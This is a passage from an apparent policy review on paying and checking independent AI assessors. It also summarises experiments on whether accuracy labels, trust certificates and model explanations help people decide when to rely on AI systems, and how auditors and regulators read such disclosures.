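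Edelman suggested making certifiers liable when they fall below a reasonable standard of care. TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its certificates, so it could largely ignore the harm its mistakes caused. Liability would give certifiers a reason to refuse doubtful applicants. However, METR has only a few dozen employees, and one large claim could bankrupt an organisation of that size. Small assessors would need insurance, and insurers would struggle to price it without a record of past claims.

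Insurers could also hire the assessors. An insurer that covers a developer's losses wants an accurate estimate of the risk, so it has less reason than the developer to want a flattering report. But it cares only about losses the policy covers. People whom a credit model wrongly refuses rarely learn of the error, let alone sue, so an insurer would lose little if the assessor missed it. Insurers have also sought to exclude some AI risks from their policies.

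Brundage and colleagues list other ways to pay assessors, such as a levy on the industry or a fund run by a regulator, but recommend none of them yet because there is so little evidence. Some of the paper's contributors have a stake in how assessors are paid. Several work for organisations that assess AI companies, and two work for the AI Underwriting Company. That company also helps fund Brundage's institute, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

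### Building a better scheme

The Gujarat package has the best evidence, and a regulator could try it on credit models. It could charge every vendor a flat fee, assign assessors at random, and have a second assessor recalculate the error rates for one model in five without warning the first. An assessor that falsified ten reports a year would have an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The scheme would also need a penalty for vendors whose models did badly, because Gujarat's factories had reason to fear what the regulator would do with an honest report.

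The PIP case is a good argument for surprise checks on the product itself, although it doesn't show how many frauds they would catch. An AI certifier could buy access as an ordinary customer and compare the answers with those of the model it assessed. This would be cheap, but routine updates would also change the answers, so the vendor would have to keep a record of every version.

Random assignment would be harder for frontier models because few assessors are qualified and a developer might reasonably object to letting a stranger inspect its most valuable secrets. A regulator could let developers reject one or two names from an approved list, though nobody has tested this for AI. That would protect developers from an obviously unsuitable assessor without letting them pick a lenient one.

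Embedded evaluation is also untested. Evaluators who spend months inside a company can learn things that a six-day visit would miss, but they may also come to see problems as the company does. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. One way to test for this among AI evaluators would be to give a second team the same evidence and compare the two teams' conclusions.

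## Whether disclosure helps the people who receive it

Even an honest assessor's report is useful only if it helps some readers make better decisions. A bank could ignore a vendor's error rates, and a loan officer could trust a certificate more than it deserves. Researchers have mostly studied this by giving members of the public different amounts of information about an AI system, then measuring what they choose, how well they do, or how much they say they trust the system.

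### Choosing between good and poor systems

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) set up a small experimental market for lemons in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*. The 330 participants each made 30 decisions about whether skin images showed cancer, whether to approve loans, and whether hotel reviews were genuine. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems. A correct decision earned 30 coins, worth about 10 pence, and a wrong one earned nothing.

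Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor. Nobody told participants how many were poor, but they learned after each decision whether the answer was right. The software replaced all ten systems each time, so participants could not find a good system and stay with it.

Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy label showing how well each system had done in tests. All the good systems had high accuracy, but so did a third of the poor ones, because a system trained on bad data can pass a test and still fail elsewhere. In a final group of 30 people, nine in ten systems were poor, and participants saw both accuracy and data quality, which together were enough to identify the good system with certainty.

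The value of the label follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

P(good | high accuracy) = (1 − λ)γ / [(1 − λ)γ + λβ]

Here λ is the share of poor systems, γ is the chance that a good system has high accuracy, and β is the chance that a poor one does. If λ is 0.6, γ is 1 and β is 1/3, the chance that a high-accuracy system is good is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or about 0.67, compared with 0.40 for a system chosen at random.

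A good system earns 27 coins per decision on average (0.9 × 30) and a poor one 4.5. Erlei and colleagues assumed from earlier studies that people would be right 55% of the time by themselves, which earns 16.5. The expected gain from delegating is:

- Without the label: 0.40 × 27 + 0.60 × 4.5 − 16.5 = −3
- With the label: 0.67 × 27 + 0.33 × 4.5 − 16.5 = +3

The label made people better at choosing a system. It made no significant difference to how often they delegated, although those with the label should have delegated and those without it should have answered for themselves.

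| Poor systems in ten | Decisions delegated, with and without the label combined | Extra coins per ten decisions with the label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 36.4 |
| 6 | 48% | 23.8 |
| 9 | 33% | 8.0 (not statistically significant) |

With three poor systems in the pool, the label added about 1.2 right answers in every ten decisions. The gain shrank as poor systems became more common, partly because the label is then less informative. Someone who chose only high-accuracy systems would still get a poor one an eighth of the time with three poor systems, a third of the time with six, and three quarters of the time with nine.

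Without a label, people overestimated the number of poor systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. They therefore delegated too little when most systems were good and too much when most were poor. Thirty rounds of feedback did little to correct this.

The fully informed group could have delegated every decision to a system that was right 90% of the time, but delegated only 57.7% of them. This cost each person 147 coins on average, the equivalent of about five right answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may be overconfident, want to stay in control, or distrust AI even when they know how well it performs. They did not test these explanations.

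They conclude that simple, enforceable disclosure rules may work better than exhaustive reporting. The experiment gives more support to the claim that simple rules work than to the claim that they work better than exhaustive reporting. The fully informed group earned 91 coins more per ten decisions than people who knew nothing about the same pool, a much bigger gain than the label produced. But that group saw only two facts about each system, so the result does not show what effect a long technical document would have.

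The gains are probably larger than a real label would bring. A system that answers only 15% of yes-or-no questions correctly is worse than a coin toss, and few real products are that bad. The label was also free and always true, and participants knew how often poor systems had high accuracy. In the loan task, participants played the lender, so their earnings do not show whether applicants would have been treated better.

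### Trust in labels, deserved or not

A certificate is simpler than an accuracy figure, and research on certificates has mostly measured trust instead of decisions. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues surveyed a sample of 302 people that matched the Swiss population by age and gender. Each person picked one low-stakes use of AI, such as route planning, and one high-stakes use, such as loan approval or medical diagnosis. They rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust the AI and how willing they would be to use it. Then they learned about the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss certificate with 35 criteria for security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, and rated the same AI again as if it had the label.

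| Average rating | Without the label | With the label | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | 9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | 8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | 6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 | 4.6 |

The label raised ratings more when the stakes were high, although low-stakes ratings started higher and had less room to rise. When asked directly, 63% of respondents preferred to have the label on the high-stakes use and 22% on the low-stakes one. European policymakers originally proposed voluntary labels for lower-risk AI. Scharowski and colleagues argue that labels could also show the public that a high-risk system meets its legal requirements.

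These figures may be too high. The same people gave both ratings, so they could guess what the researchers were looking for, and they risked nothing by saying they would trust an imaginary hiring tool. The foundation behind the label also paid for part of the survey, though it had no role in the design or analysis.

Scharowski and colleagues did not vary how good the AI was, so they cannot say whether the extra trust was deserved. Some of their 12 interviewees warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". Interviewees also misread what the label covered. Only two correctly guessed the meaning of "fair user interaction", although the official definition of "security" matched what 11 of them had in mind.

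*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) gives stronger evidence that a good label raises trust in a product whether or not the product has earned it. Pfeuffer showed 100 people in Germany and Austria pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some pictures had a randomly assigned red, yellow or green label that supposedly showed how well the product met the European Commission's criteria for trustworthy AI. Trust, acceptance and intention to use the product all rose from red to green, and people said they would pay more for a higher rating. Those who knew more about AI reacted more strongly to the labels.

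Participants could not check the labels and had no reason to doubt them, so believing them was sensible. Most people who see a certificate are in the same position. Trust would have served people well in Erlei and colleagues' experiment, where the labels were true, but it would have misled them about TRUSTe's privacy seal, because websites with the seal were more likely than others to be untrustworthy. Public trust in a certificate therefore cannot replace checks on the certifier.

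Pfeuffer also found that people judged unlabelled products much like those with a yellow label. If buyers did the same under a voluntary scheme, a vendor that expected a red label would do better without one. Jin and colleagues found a similar lack of scepticism about missing information in the laboratory. However, participants in Pfeuffer's experiment had no reason to think that a company had hidden a bad rating, and they might be more suspicious if they knew that companies could. Scharowski and colleagues point out that a missing voluntary label is ambiguous, because the product may have failed an audit or never had one. A compulsory label with several grades would remove this ambiguity.

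People also care who awards a label. In the Swiss survey, 49% of answers named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and 5% a company. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) found more mixed views in interviews about AI labels. Some people preferred self-certification, and others preferred a third party.

### Explanations and over-reliance

Unlike a label, an explanation of a single decision could help users by showing them when the system is wrong. The main worry is that it will instead cause over-reliance, which *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines as accepting an AI system's output when it is incorrect, or delegating a decision when that is inappropriate. Even an explanation that describes the system with perfect accuracy can leave people no better at spotting mistakes.

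Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether disclosure helps people by using interpretable models, whose explanations are accurate by design. In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model had either two inputs or eight, and participants saw either its whole formula or a black box. Everyone got almost the same predictions, so only the presentation differed.

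People who saw the two-input formula were much better at guessing the model's predictions. But they were no more likely to follow those predictions on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

The formula also made it harder to notice a large mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overvalued a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, at $1.5 million. The formula showed the cause of the error, yet people who could see it gave estimates closer to the model's than people who saw a black box did. People shown the two-input formula estimated $1.48 million on average. The result held in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

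Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra detail distracted people from how unusual the apartment was. Two further experiments fit that explanation. When people made their own estimates before seeing the model's, those with the formula did no worse than the others. The disadvantage disappeared when a message warned that an apartment was unusual. A bank could do the same by having loan officers record their own view before seeing the model's prediction and by flagging applications unlike those in the training data.

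Written explanations from language models may not improve people's decisions, even though they are easier to read than a formula. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and some also saw its explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations led people to follow the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

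Relying more on the model may improve accuracy only slightly, because the model was right only about 70% of the time. If an explanation made people follow it 5 percentage points more often, whether it was right or wrong, they would gain 3.5 points of accuracy where it was right and lose 1.5 where it was wrong, for a net gain of 2 points. A gain that small is easy to miss in an experiment of this size. To help much more, the explanation would have to raise reliance mainly where the model was right. Marusich and colleagues found tentative signs that the more persuasive explanations did the opposite, making people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

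*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which explanations alone did not reduce over-reliance and sometimes increased it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes a similar pattern for language models. It also cites studies in which people relied on a model less when they were told how uncertain it was, and evidence that people notice inconsistent answers more readily than incorrect ones.

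Explanations can work better on some tasks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |
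| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| A language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

On the LSAT questions, the language model's explanations helped with both right and wrong answers, though people still missed more than half of the errors. The explanations probably helped because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can check each step of the argument. Nobody can check in the same way whether a student's study habits will lead to a pass. Credit decisions are more like predicting whether a student will pass. A loan officer can confirm that an applicant missed a payment, but not that the missed payment deserves the weight the model gives it.

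Explanations can also help a rejected applicant correct an error or decide what to change before applying again, and these experiments do not measure those uses. So although the experiments on over-reliance are a reason not to count on explanations to protect against bad predictions, they do not justify withholding explanations from applicants.

### What different groups ask for

Smith and colleagues asked end-users, builders and policymakers which of 13 transparency features mattered to them, and whether the generative AI tools they used had these features. All three groups rated every feature as important, but end-users were the least likely to say their tools had them.

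The gap is clearest in documentation. Only 32% of end-users had heard of or used model cards, compared with 76% of builders and 70% of policymakers. The figures for system cards were 29%, 73% and 68%. Even end-users who knew about system cards found them less useful than builders did. Laws such as SB 53 let developers put the required information in these documents, so that information will reach few ordinary users directly.

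People's preferences also depend on the task. When end-users imagined asking a simple, low-stakes question, 12% chose limits on what the system should be used for as one of their three most useful features. When they imagined asking about their health, 44% did. In the health scenario, 74% chose sources, 66% a plain-language explanation, 39% an indication of how confident the system was, and only 4% an independent audit.

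Confidence indicators were among the biggest unmet needs for all three groups, and some experimental evidence supports providing them. Marusich and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which people made better decisions when given information about uncertainty than when given a prediction alone. The evidence for explanations is weaker, although more people asked for them. Sources have the advantage that users can check them.

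Labels that identify AI content were a low priority for the people they are meant to inform. Smith and colleagues report that about a third of policymakers treated disclosure of AI involvement as a priority, but only 13% to 15% of end-users and builders did. They object to calling disclosure laws such as Article 50 of the EU's AI Act "transparency legislation", because the name suggests that legislators have dealt with the larger problem.

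These results reflect what people notice as well as what developers provide. An end-user may say that a tool has no privacy information because they never opened the settings page. Of the 400 respondents, 121 could not say whether independent audits were available. Making existing information easier to find might close some of the gap without any new disclosure.

### Auditors, journalists and regulators

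The experiments on labels and explanations are weak evidence about professional readers, because most participants were laypeople making quick decisions for a small payment. An auditor may spend weeks on one system, compare thousands of cases and question the people who built it.

An auditor looks for faults in the model, whereas a loan officer has to judge one applicant, much as participants in the apartment experiments had to price one apartment. Someone checking the apartment formula for faults would probably question the $350,000 per bathroom, just as Caruana and colleagues noticed that their pneumonia model treated asthma as protective. An interpretable model could therefore help an auditor even if it didn't help the person using it.

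Expertise does not guarantee good use of the information. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite a study in which data scientists over-trusted and misused both SHAP and a tool for additive models. Erlei and colleagues describe mixed results for doctors. Radiologists made better decisions with AI advice when its predictions were certain, but failed to adjust properly when they were uncertain. In another study, endoscopists combined the AI's advice with their own judgement sensibly. These experts were all using or building a system, so this evidence does not show how well an independent auditor would do.

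The best evidence on professional readers is how they have used real disclosures. New York's state comptroller found far more possible problems than city officials had found in the same hiring audits, so the difference came from who read them and how carefully. Few job applicants could have done this themselves. Scharowski and colleagues argue more generally that end-users depend on auditors and regulators to interpret technical documentation.

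Disclosure can help people who never see it if it changes what sellers do. Erlei and colleagues cite research showing that prominent hygiene grades sent customers to cleaner restaurants and also led restaurants to improve their practices. Diners who ignore the grades benefit from those improvements too. An experiment with a fixed set of AI systems cannot detect this kind of benefit, because no developer in it can respond by building a better system.

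Sellers can also improve the published figures without improving the service. The same review of earlier research mentions public report cards for health care, which influenced patients' choices but also led providers to be more selective about whom they treated. A lender that had to publish its error rates might discourage applications from people whose risk is hard to estimate. Its figures would improve while those people lost access to credit, and a regulator would notice only if it also tracked who was applying.
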